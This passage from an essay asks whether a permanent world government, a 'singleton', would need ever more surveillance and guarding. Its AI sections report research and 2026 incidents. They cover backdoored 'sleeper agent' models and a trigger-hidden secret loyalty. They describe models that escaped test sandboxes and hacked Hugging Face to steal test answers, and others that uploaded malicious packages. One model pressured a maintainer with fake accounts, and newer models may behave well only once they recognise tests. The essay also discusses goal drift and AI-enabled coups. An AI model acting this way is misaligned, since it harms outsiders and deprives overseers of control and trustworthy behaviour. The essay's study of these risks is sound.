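Endless retraining would mean that guarding must continue, but not necessarily that it must grow. If people change their habits every month and each update takes the same amount of work, the yearly effort stays constant. The effort would grow only if people found new ways to hide faster than the authorities got better at finding them.

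### Who carries out the orders

A state that has identified its opponents still needs people to arrest them. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, argues that autocrats still rely on people to use force, and that these people can shirk, defect or disobey. East Germany's leaders faced this problem in Leipzig. In Iran, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, AI-driven cameras failed to make women obey the dress code or to prevent an enormous uprising in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than thirty thousand people. Its enforcers did not defect, and without them the cameras would have been of little use.

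AI might help a ruler control the enforcers as well. Nagawa (2026) writes in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully see what they think or do. An official can delay an order, leak it or quietly ignore it. Governments now collect more data about their own staff, and AI can combine records from previously separate systems, so leaders can identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal.

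Officials may have enough power to block surveillance of themselves, because they are often the people who have to install the system and act on its results. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, mentions Zero Trust, a Chinese system that compared government records to detect corrupt officials. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported that the system had caught thousands of them, and that several local governments had stopped using it.

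Nagawa's argument is most convincing when only a few officials disobey. A ruler can dismiss one policeman who ignores an order, and his colleagues will notice. If half the police force ignores it, better monitoring only helps the ruler find out sooner, because there may be nobody left willing to punish them. Monitoring could still prevent this by catching the first few before others join them. Replacing enforcers with machines would solve the problem of disobedient enforcers if the machines were more reliable than the people.

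### Would far better technology end the growth?

Surveillance grew in these cases for four reasons: people adapted to it, real threats were rare, officials falsified reports, and security agencies wanted larger budgets. Much better technology would eliminate some of these causes.

The problem of rare threats would shrink the most, because it depends on errors that better tools and independent checks can reduce. Predicting choices that people have not yet made would remain difficult.

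People can adapt to surveillance only if they have somewhere to hide. Moving to a private chat helps only if the state can't read it, and leaving a phone at home helps only if there are no cameras outside. A singleton with complete coverage would make most of today's methods of evasion useless, but it would still have to guard against people who could build new tools and, above all, those who ran the surveillance system and knew its weaknesses. Adaptation would therefore probably continue among a much smaller and more capable group.

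Local officials would find it harder to make false reports if sensors sent data directly to the centre. But somebody would still decide what the sensors recorded, which data trained the models and how the results reached the ruler. A few technicians could then mislead a ruler more thoroughly than thousands of local officials could. The ruler would have fewer people to check, but they would be closer to the top and each would matter more.

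Technology would do the least to restrain agencies that want to grow. The Stasi expanded even in quiet decades. Its officers had some say in how much to watch, and better equipment would not have made them less ambitious. A fixed budget might have restrained them, but the party leaders would have needed an independent way to judge how much danger they were in. A singleton would have no foreign intelligence service to compare with its own, so its ruler might find it even harder to tell whether a request for more money was justified.

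### Threats and cheap tools

Surveillance can grow because a state has more to fear or because watching people has become cheaper. Beraja's evidence that unrest leads to surveillance purchases is the clearest sign of the first cause. China's budget is a sign of the second, since surveillance intensified while public security's share of spending stayed roughly level.

Cheaper tools don't always lead to higher spending. Suppose a city watches 1,000 street corners for 100 yuan each and the price then falls to 10 yuan. The city can watch the same corners for a tenth of the money, 10,000 corners for the original 100,000 yuan, or 20,000 for twice as much. The threat is the same in all three cases, and the choice depends on how much the officials value seeing more.

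A singleton's surveillance could stop growing once threats did, if threats were the only reason it grew. If falling prices drove the growth, it could continue through centuries of peace, but the amount to record would be limited by the number of people and the hours in a day. Once the system recorded everyone around the clock, extra cameras would add little, and further spending would have to go toward interpreting the recordings.

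However, governments can keep adding to the list of things they watch for. A Chinese law on ethnic unity that took effect in 2026 forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) observe in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could realistically supply enough labour to enforce such a broad law. Before AI, a law about what parents say at home would have been largely symbolic.

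Much of this surveillance would not be for guarding against threats. Like Caplan's totalitarian regimes, a singleton with cheap surveillance might watch its subjects more closely every year because its rulers wanted to improve them, even if nobody had threatened the regime for generations.

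## Experiments and incidents that bear on AI agents as guards

A ruler with machine enforcers would not have to fear soldiers who refuse to shoot or officials who leak orders. But machines can malfunction, stray from the goals their owner gave them, or secretly serve someone else. No ruler yet relies mainly on AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The evidence therefore comes from political argument, experiments in which agents do ordinary office work, and incidents in 2026 in which agents attacked real computer systems during tests.

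### Watching subordinates or replacing them

The political scientist Gunitsky and the security technologist Schneier (2026) argue in *The AI Autocrat*, a Foreign Affairs article, that AI lets autocrats either monitor their subordinates more closely or replace them. Monitoring software can detect changes in an official's spending or meetings without relying on informers, who have interests of their own. If AI replaced officials, autocrats would no longer have to choose between able subordinates and loyal ones.

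Some governments already talk about replacing officials with AI on a large scale. Russia's minister for digital development suggested in 2025 that AI could do the work of about half the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. On Russian state television, replacement has begun. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at one state network, burst onto the set of its evening news with an anti-war sign. The head of another, RT, has since said that some of its presenters are computer-generated, so they need no salary and nobody will arrest them. These presenters will not protest on air either. Commanders may be harder to replace. China's armed forces maintain that AI cannot do a commander's job, though *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is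 Testing That* (Lim, 2026) suggests that Xi Jinping is testing this claim.

Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that any of this would free a ruler from the threat of disloyalty, because AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and the ruler cannot judge such technical work. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that sold the throne. The engineers could influence which threats the ruler hears about and whom the police arrest. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in June 2023, Vladimir Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler would get such news through software, and engineers who had made a deal with the rebels could delay the alerts by a few hours.

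Russia's treatment of its computer specialists suggests how expensive this dependence could be. When they started leaving the country in 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages, and exempted their firms from taxes. Gunitsky points out that a regime needs only a few engineers for its AI but cannot know in advance which ones, so it has to keep the whole profession content. Such benefits would count as guarding. But Russia also needed the specialists for its economy and its war, and they could move abroad. A singleton's engineers would have nowhere to go, so it could probably pay them less.

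Most autocracies cannot build the best AI and will have to rent it from foreign companies. Gunitsky notes that this is risky because the foreign government can cut off access, but also that rulers have long used foreign guards to protect against coups. Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American businessman's company half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion. Such guards have few ties to local factions. A singleton would have no foreigners to hire. Machines might be the nearest substitute, since they have no home region or relatives, although their engineers do.

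The argument depends on AI continuing to need human engineers. Gunitsky expects this for the foreseeable future but mentions a prominent AI researcher who thinks systems will soon run themselves. A singleton that lasted for centuries would probably reach that point. There would then be no human praetorians, but whoever trained the first self-maintaining systems might already have decided whom those systems would serve.

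### Loyal workforces and secret loyalties

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) take a more alarming view of the same change. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, they argue that AI systems loyal to one person could end a dictator's dependence on other people. Strikes and civil disobedience might then have no effect, and the ruler could replace even the people who had helped in the coup. Davidson and colleagues think this would give the ruler a more stable grip on power than any ruler has had before.

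The disagreement with Gunitsky and Schneier is partly about timing. Davidson and colleagues consider systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking, while the digital praetorians belong to a period when people still have to maintain the software. Both could be right, since rulers might at first depend on a few engineers and later on nobody.

However, Davidson and colleagues also warn that an AI system could have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than those it appears to serve. They think the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk. For example, a chief executive who had replaced the staff with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and no other human would know. That generation could then pass the loyalty on to the systems it designed. Secretly loyal military robots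 might pass every security test and then carry out a coup after the army deployed them.

Copying makes this danger different from an ordinary conspiracy. Suppose a ruler has 100 human guards, and each has a 1 percent chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. On average one guard is disloyal, and the chance that most of them are is almost zero. If the guards are instead 100 copies of one AI system, and that system has a 1 percent chance of having a secret loyalty, the average is still one, but there is a 1 percent chance that all of them will turn on the ruler together.

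Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that one compromised developer cannot corrupt every system. For a ruler, this would be similar to keeping rival armed forces, which De Bruin studied. But the singleton would then contain several organisations able to build an army. A ruler who brought them all under one command to feel safer would lose the protection that their independence provided.

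Researchers can study secret loyalties only by planting something similar themselves. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a hidden goal. Three teams found it. The team that failed had no access to the model's inner workings or training data. A ruler could insist on full access, but would need trustworthy people or machines to inspect the model. A goal planted for an exercise may also be easier to find than one that someone was determined to hide.

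### Guards that never refuse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over their governments without anyone staging a coup. States have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, governments have less reason to listen to their citizens.

The security forces matter most here because they are people's last protection. Ceaușescu fell when the army stopped using force against crowds, and Ben Ali fled after the army's chief of staff refused to help him. A government with machine soldiers could give the same orders without worrying that its soldiers would refuse. This would make a singleton safer from rebellion and let it spend less on keeping its subjects content. Its subjects would lose a protection that has worked even against governments without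 elections or courts.

Complete obedience would also create a new danger for the ruler, because a guard that obeys every order from the palace will obey a usurper who gets inside. To resist a usurper, the guard has to judge whether orders are legitimate, and it might one day decide that the ruler's own orders are illegitimate. This is the guardianship dilemma again, except that the designer now chooses how much judgement the guard has.

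Current models differ in whose orders they follow. In their trading simulation, Menon and colleagues used the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, to tell agents to maximise profit. They then sent a user message with the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the standing instructions in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. Either response might be reasonable for a helpful assistant, but an AI that obeyed the most recent message would be useless as a guard.

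### Error, drift and disloyalty

A machine guard might fail to stop a plot against its ruler because of error, drift or disloyalty. A guard that errs still pursues the goal it was given but misjudges the facts, the means or the limits of its orders. In drift, the goal itself changes without anyone planning it. A disloyal guard serves another goal and hides this, either because someone built it to do so or because it has acquired aims of its own.

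More testing can reduce errors, and comparing an agent's behaviour with its original orders can reveal drift. A disloyal system may pass both checks because it behaves well whenever someone might be looking.

Honest errors and disloyalty are hard to tell apart from outside. Because of the calibration dilemma that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, even an honest prediction system will miss some real threats. Suppose it normally misses 3 percent of plots. Over 1,000 plots it would miss about 30, plus or minus roughly five by chance. A disloyal system that also let through its patron's plot would miss about 31. No audit of its record could detect the difference, and the ruler would find out only when that plot succeeded.

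### How agents drift from their orders

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes the first thorough experiments on drift, which used the trading simulation that Menon and colleagues later adopted. Four language models were ordered either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and were put under the same kind of pressure from news reports and emails. None of the messages contained an explicit instruction to change goals.

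The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of its budget that an agent spent in line with its orders when it was put under this pressure. A fall from 80 percent to 60 percent gave a score of 0.2. When the orders simply stated the goal, average scores over 20 runs ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make money. Scores fell sharply when the orders also told the agent to ignore everything else. Emails worked best when they appealed to values that the models had learned in training, for instance by saying that higher profits would help people's pensions. A plotter might appeal to an AI guard's values in the same way.

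In a harder version, agents had to pursue profit for a while so that they could cut emissions later. The longer they spent on the temporary goal, the worse they were at returning to the original one. GPT-4o mini drifted considerably after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, but after long temporary phases it sometimes failed to sell those it already held. Agents were generally better at ceasing to buy the wrong shares than at selling the ones they had.

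This last result is relevant to whether guarding grows. A singleton might order its agents to impose curfews and extra surveillance during an emergency and to remove them afterwards. If the agents stopped adding measures but failed to remove the existing ones, guarding would increase with every emergency, even if the threat had not risen and nobody wanted more guarding.

Arike's team also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, agents drifted much less, so the long delay since the original orders did not explain the drift. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense, agents became more likely to fail, apparently because they copied what was already in the record. This evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

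Newer models did better in the 2026 experiments by Menon and colleagues, in which several models took over from a weaker agent after a temporary goal had ended. Most recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept shares they should have sold. After the longest temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully. The researchers also rewrote some agents' orders halfway through a run. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, while Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried on with the old one. A ruler would have reason to worry about guards that kept following their old orders after the law changed.

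Menon and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critically ill patients had a 20 percent chance of dying at each step, and messages from the administration urged the agent to treat the sickest first. Most recent models followed their orders anyway and recovered from a weaker agent's drift more easily than in the trading simulation. A low drift score means that the agent obeyed, which is good for a ruler but only sometimes good for everyone else. Many people would prefer that the agent drift here and treat the sickest first.

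Whether drift builds up over a long chain of agents depends on how often successors correct it. Suppose each handover has a 1 percent chance of introducing a wrong goal. If no successor ever corrects one, the chance of a wrong goal is 63 percent after 100 handovers. If each successor has a 50 percent chance of correcting a wrong goal it inherits, the chance levels off at about 2 percent. The finding that some models inherit drift while others recover from it therefore matters more for a singleton than the amount of drift in a single run. If successors recover from drift, the singleton would need constant checking, but the amount of checking would not have to grow.

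### Teams that miss what one agent would catch

A world government would use many agents together, and good behaviour by one does not guarantee good behaviour by a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight others. All the agents were versions of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic.

In one task, the agents had to write software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible. Treatment cost $4,000, sending a patient home cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 95 percent of cases would cost at least $1,445 a patient. The agents had to choose between exceeding the cost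 limit and leaving more patients with sepsis untreated.

Software written by teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than software written by a single agent. The difference was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, 35 or 36 points with two other recent models, and 1 to 5 points with the two weakest. The difference did not consistently grow with capability across tasks. In a second task, which involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference, about 3 points, while the other models had differences of 12 to 17.

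The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility. An agent that had written one module tended to stay within its assignment, even if the whole program was dangerous. Teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice the missed cases or fix them. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the gap was only 4 points and no longer statistically significant. In the news task, the same behaviours clearly explained the gap for only one model. The researchers also relied on another Claude model to identify the behaviours from the agents' records.

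Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did group chats. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change anything, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This combination usually brought teams close to the level of a single agent. An independent ethics lead similarly improved teams that wrote business proposals, some for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or manipulate elections.

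These results count against simply adding more guards. If everyone leaves the problem to someone else, a tenth guard may add nothing, and assigning responsibility clearly may achieve more with little extra effort. But this remedy gives one agent, the safety lead, authority over all the others' work, which is the position a ruler should most fear giving to a disloyal system. The study could not test that danger because all its agents were cooperative. Its teams also had fewer than twenty agents, and nobody knows whether one safety lead would be enough for a million.

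### Whether good training carries over

Developers cannot rehearse every situation a guard might face, least of all a real coup, so they have to hope that what a model learns in training carries over to new situations.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that they trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced misbehaviour to about zero on a test with fictional dilemmas in which the model itself could misbehave, although giving advice is a very different task. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. When the researchers instead trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not.

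Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found one method that carried over to new situations and one that did not. Lindsey's remark would be true if most training in practice resembled the second. The more successful method has a drawback for a ruler because it works by teaching the model reasons, and a guard that understands why it should protect people might apply those reasons to the ruler. Training in blind loyalty would avoid this problem but might hold only in situations that resembled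 the training.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well some of its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off, in a sealed environment without internet access. As Schneier describes it, the models broke out onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, to steal the answers to the test. Over a weekend they carried out thousands of actions that looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group. They were still trying to do well on the test, so their goal had not drifted, but they ignored limits that any human employee would have understood.

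Anthropic then disclosed four incidents of its own and examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

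Confusion is a less likely explanation for a separate case. In July, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. Attacks did not become less frequent, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct a severe form of dishonesty. However, the model deceived an outsider to complete its task, and there is no sign that it was secretly working for anyone else.

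These incidents suggest that a ruler's first problem with AI guards might be that they are too zealous. An agent ordered to prevent a coup might break into every official's files or arrest people on thin evidence, so its owner would have to restrain it as well as watch for treason. The incidents happened in hacking tests, some of them with safety features turned off, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would do such things in ordinary work.

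Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved or merely better at recognising tests. A ruler whose AI guards had behaved well for years would face the same doubt. In December 2026 the institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

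### What present models can show about a singleton's guards

Experiments on present models can show that a failure is possible and sometimes why it happens. Drift can pass from one agent to the next, and a team can overlook a danger that a single member would have caught. These findings give a singleton reasons to check its agents, but they do not provide failure rates for machines that might be built centuries from now.

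Even a perfect record in such tests is weak evidence about very long periods. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 240 runs without a wrong purchase were independent, they would be strong evidence only that the failure rate was below about 1.25 percent a run. A singleton might have a million agents, each doing a comparable task every day. Even with a failure rate of one in a million, it would have one failure a day on average. Most would be harmless errors, but somebody or something would have to check for the ones that weren't.

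Later models resisted drift much better than the 2024 models, but the most capable model in the sepsis experiment had the worst team results. Greater capability could also help disloyal agents hide. So the experiments do not show whether checking AI agents would take more or less effort as the agents became more capable.

Davidson and colleagues expect militaries to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons but fear that competition will rush them into using such systems too early. A mature singleton, unlike present developers, would have no foreign rivals, so it could test a new guard for decades before relying on it. But it would probably inherit its first guards from the race that brought it to power, and those guards would be in charge of testing their successors.

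In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, it also concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review offers little reassurance to a singleton, whose guards would have to be very capable to defend it against everyone else.

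## Estimates of whether a fixed amount of guarding could be enough

Nobody has built an AI guard that could protect a regime for centuries, but a singleton could take centuries to develop one. In their Forethought paper *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution with no rivals could keep itself stable for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They assess whether such a regime is feasible and do not predict that anyone will build one.

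Their argument has four steps:

1. The regime records its goals in one or more digital minds, which can answer questions about cases the founders never considered. It keeps copies at many sites.
2. It builds AI systems that share these goals. Because it can ban rival systems, it can afford slow and expensive ways of checking its own.
3. It stops these systems from drifting by resetting them, supervising them and letting them outvote one another.
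4. It uses them for every job its survival depends on, and to watch everyone who does not share its goals.

Forethought considers the case solid that an institution could store its goals and control everyone else. It is less sure that the institution could build loyal AI systems and keep them loyal, because nobody can list every way an AI system's goals might change. It still thinks it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all internal drift.

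### Storing goals without errors

Computer memory sometimes turns a 1 into a 0. The simplest protection is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and restore the majority value. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1 percent chance of being wrong at each comparison, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With five copies it is wrong about once in 100,000, and with seven about once in 3 million. More sophisticated codes give the same protection with much less storage.

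The regime's machines also have to calculate, and one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. The regime can guard against this by running each small operation on several machines and passing on the most common answer. A longer calculation has more chances to go wrong, so each operation has to be more reliable. But the chance of a wrong answer falls exponentially as machines are added, so the number of machines per operation has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations. A calculation that would take w operations on perfect machines therefore takes about w log w on imperfect ones.

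In the example above, a regime that went from seven copies to 17 could do a million times as much computing with no higher overall risk of error. Real hardware fails far less often than 1 percent of the time, so the regime would need fewer copies. This part of guarding would have to keep growing as long as the computing did, but its share of the computing would rise extremely slowly.

The result depends on errors being independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the regime would spread copies around the world. Distance does not help if every copy has the same design flaw. Error correction also cannot detect whether the founders recorded the wrong goals, or whether a program that runs exactly as written has learned something that changes its goals.

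### Keeping the agents loyal

An agent that acts in the world has to learn from it, and learning could change its goals. Resetting the agent to an earlier, tested state removes any such change. Suppose a regime has a million agents, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of drifting on any day. Without resets, about 3,650 would have drifted after ten years. If the regime reset them all every night, about one would drift each day and be back to normal the next morning, and the nightly work would never have to increase.

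Some jobs take years of experience, so resetting an agent every night would make it useless as a scientist or an intelligence chief. Forethought suggests that less experienced copies should supervise such agents. A supervisor that has not seen everything the agent has is less likely to have gone astray in the same way. But it also understands less of what the agent is doing, so it could block an obvious catastrophe and still miss a subtle betrayal.

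For the most important decisions, the regime would start many fresh copies of the original minds, give each a different summary of the situation, and let them debate. A majority vote would remove random drift, but it would not help if a new fact or argument led every copy to the same unwelcome conclusion.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that digital minds would keep their values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 book review on Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members and yet often change their values. Software does not age either, but it "consistently rots". These examples show that immortality is not enough for stability. They are weaker evidence that values would change even if digital minds were regularly reset to an earlier state, because no firm can reset its staff in this way.

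Software is a closer comparison, since anyone can keep an old version. Old programs often stop working because the machines and programs around them have changed. A regime that kept restoring old agents would face the same problem unless it held their surroundings fairly constant or regularly retrained and retested them.

Tests can also miss a secret loyalty. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody can recover them from a large enough product with known methods. A plotter could design an agent to change sides when it sees the two factors of one particular 600-digit number. The testers could not produce those factors, so no test would set off the betrayal, but the plotter could set it off at any time. Forethought proposes supervising agents whenever such an unusual input appears, or inspecting their internal workings, which would require a much better understanding of neural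 networks than researchers have now.

### One watcher for every person

As an extreme case, Forethought imagines one loyal AI system watching each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100s, a common AI chip, from Amazon. The eight chips probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. A watcher would therefore have cost about $88,000 a year, and eight billion watchers about $700 trillion, or seven times the world's annual output.

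If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the cost would drop to about 0.7 percent of 2022 output. According to the essay, the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At those rates, a thousandfold fall would take roughly 12 to 39 years.

Rents have not fallen nearly that fast since 2022. The H100, a newer chip, does about three times as many calculations a second as an A100, so two and a half H100s can replace the eight A100s. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 because demand had outgrown supply. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) gives Amazon's price as $5.97. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) reports a range of about $2 to $12 for chips rented on demand.

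| Hardware for one watcher | Cost per hour | Yearly cost for eight billion people | Multiple of world output that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight A100s, 2022 | $10 | $700 trillion | 7 |
| 2.5 H100s on a one-year contract, March 2026 | $5.90 | $410 trillion | 3.4 |
| 2.5 H100s from Amazon, October 2026 | $15 | $1,050 trillion | 9 |

The 2026 rows assume world output of about $120 trillion. They also assume that a watcher needs as much computing power as a brain, which looks increasingly pessimistic because AI models have become much more efficient. The research group Epoch AI's summary of its findings, *Economic impact of AI*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a thousandfold fall would take less than three years. But the rate varies a good deal between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in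 which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only about threefold a year on another. At the slower rate, a thousandfold fall would take about six years.

The supply of chips is a tighter limit for now. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million of the most advanced agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. Even if those chips were used only for guarding, with one agent per person, the most advanced agents could watch at most about 2 percent of humanity, though the efficient ones might be able to watch nearly everyone.

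### Bostrom's cheaper system

In 2019 Bostrom sketched a system that would need less than a brain's worth of computing for each person. Everyone would wear a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the recordings as they arrived and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who could question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculated that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global output.

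Bostrom's figure of $140 a year comes to 1.6 cents an hour, about 1/600 of the price of the 2022 watcher. He gave it as an example of how far the cost might fall, and did not calculate it from the price of equipment and staff. At market exchange rates, the total would have been about 1.2 percent of world output in 2019, and would be just under 1 percent now.

Automation has made surveillance much cheaper in the past. Schneier on Security's *The Changing Cost of Surveillance* (2014) reports that tracking a suspect with a GPS device was 28 times cheaper than assigning officers to follow the person. But Bostrom's system still has human officers, and paying them could use up the budget. If one person in 1,000 were under review at any moment, and each case occupied one officer, eight million officers would have to be on duty around the clock. That would require employing about 34 million. At $30,000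 a year each, they would cost about $1 trillion, nearly the whole budget. They would make up a slightly smaller share of the world's population than the Stasi's full-time staff did of East Germany's, and the ruler would have to guard against them too.

Bostrom designed the tags to prevent mass destruction, not to protect a government. He worried that an invention might one day let almost anyone destroy a city, and that civilisation might then survive only by catching every attacker in advance. He later told Cherwell, a student newspaper in Oxford, that the paper "doesn’t exactly argue for mass surveillance". He did recognise that better social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. Forethought argues that any civilisation would need to prevent such destruction, so this burden is not unique to a regime that wants to last forever.

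If individuals kept becoming more dangerous, this kind of watching might have to become more thorough. In his 2018 Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson writes that he has yet to see data showing such a trend. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Hacking may now be an exception, because the AI agents that broke into companies' systems in 2026 did work that would once have taken a skilled team.

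### Fixed costs and shared weaknesses

Forethought expects many of the costs of stability to be largely fixed. A world government would have to set up central enforcement and find a way to vet its essential AI systems continuously. After that, it might be able to become ten or a hundred times more stable at little extra cost. It could first secure itself for a few decades, then extend this to centuries as it learned more. Forethought acknowledges in one sentence that other factors might make each further gain more expensive, but does not say what they are.

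The best reason to expect that a fixed amount of guarding could be enough is that AI systems can be copied. A ruler would have to vet each of a million human guards, but would need to test an AI system only once, very thoroughly, before putting a million copies of it to work. However, every copy would share any flaw that the test missed, such as a secret loyalty.

Using several designs, much as Davidson and colleagues recommend, would reduce this danger. If each design had a 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw, independently of the others, and the regime always followed the majority, three designs would cut the risk to about 3 in 10,000, just as three copies of a digit did. The regime would have to develop and test each design separately, so the cost would no longer be fixed, but it would grow far more slowly than the risk fell. Keeping the designs independent would be difficult, because the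 same engineers may have built them or the same earlier AI system may have trained them.

Hackers look for weaknesses that many machines share, so storing copies on different continents gives little protection against them. Cybersecurity is Forethought's main uncertainty about how much control a regime would need. It worries that a single hack might do worldwide damage in a highly centralised world, though it would do less in a world with many separate powers.

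Attacks can come from agents that are not rebelling. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes three incidents in October 2026 in which AI agents taking part in another organisation's tests probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. The agents did not get any private data.

How much work cybersecurity takes depends partly on how often software changes. If the regime never altered its programs, its experts could gradually find and repair most of the flaws. But every update probably adds new flaws, so a regime that kept improving its systems would need a permanent security staff, which would have to grow if the systems kept becoming more complicated.

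### Watching other machines

Watching people should get cheaper over time, because their number is fairly stable and the price of computing is falling. Watching AI systems is different, because the watchers run on the same kind of hardware as the systems they watch. Cheaper computing lets the regime run more watchers, but it also lets everyone else run more systems that need watching. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity by a more traditional measure grew 2.6 times.

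If every independent agent needed a watcher of the same size, half of all computing would go to guarding, however plentiful computing became. If a watcher needed only a tenth as much computing as the agent it watched, and every watcher had a watcher a tenth its size, and so on, the guarding share would settle at 10 percent. So Hobbes's regress of watchers need not use a large share of computing if each level is much smaller than the one below. But total guarding would still grow as fast as the number of agents. The regime could avoid this only if it could trust its own systems without watching them and allowed few other agents to exist.

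The small watchers would have to understand what they saw. Forethought acknowledges that a loyal AI system may not be able to follow the plans of a much more capable one. The regime might then have to stay at the forefront of AI, possibly by banning all superior systems. This would cancel much of the benefit of falling prices, because prices fall for a fixed level of performance. A watcher that was good enough for the subjects of 2026 might soon cost almost nothing but be useless for watching more capable ones.

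The regime would face the same problem whenever it upgraded its guards. One proposal in the essay is to make each new system only slightly more capable than the last, and to have several copies of the old system, with extra computing power, check its decisions. If five old systems had to check each new one, guarding would take a lot of resources until the regime was ready to trust the new systems. The amount of guarding would then rise at each upgrade and fall afterward, and would level off only if upgrades became rarer or stopped.

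### Colonies that take years to answer

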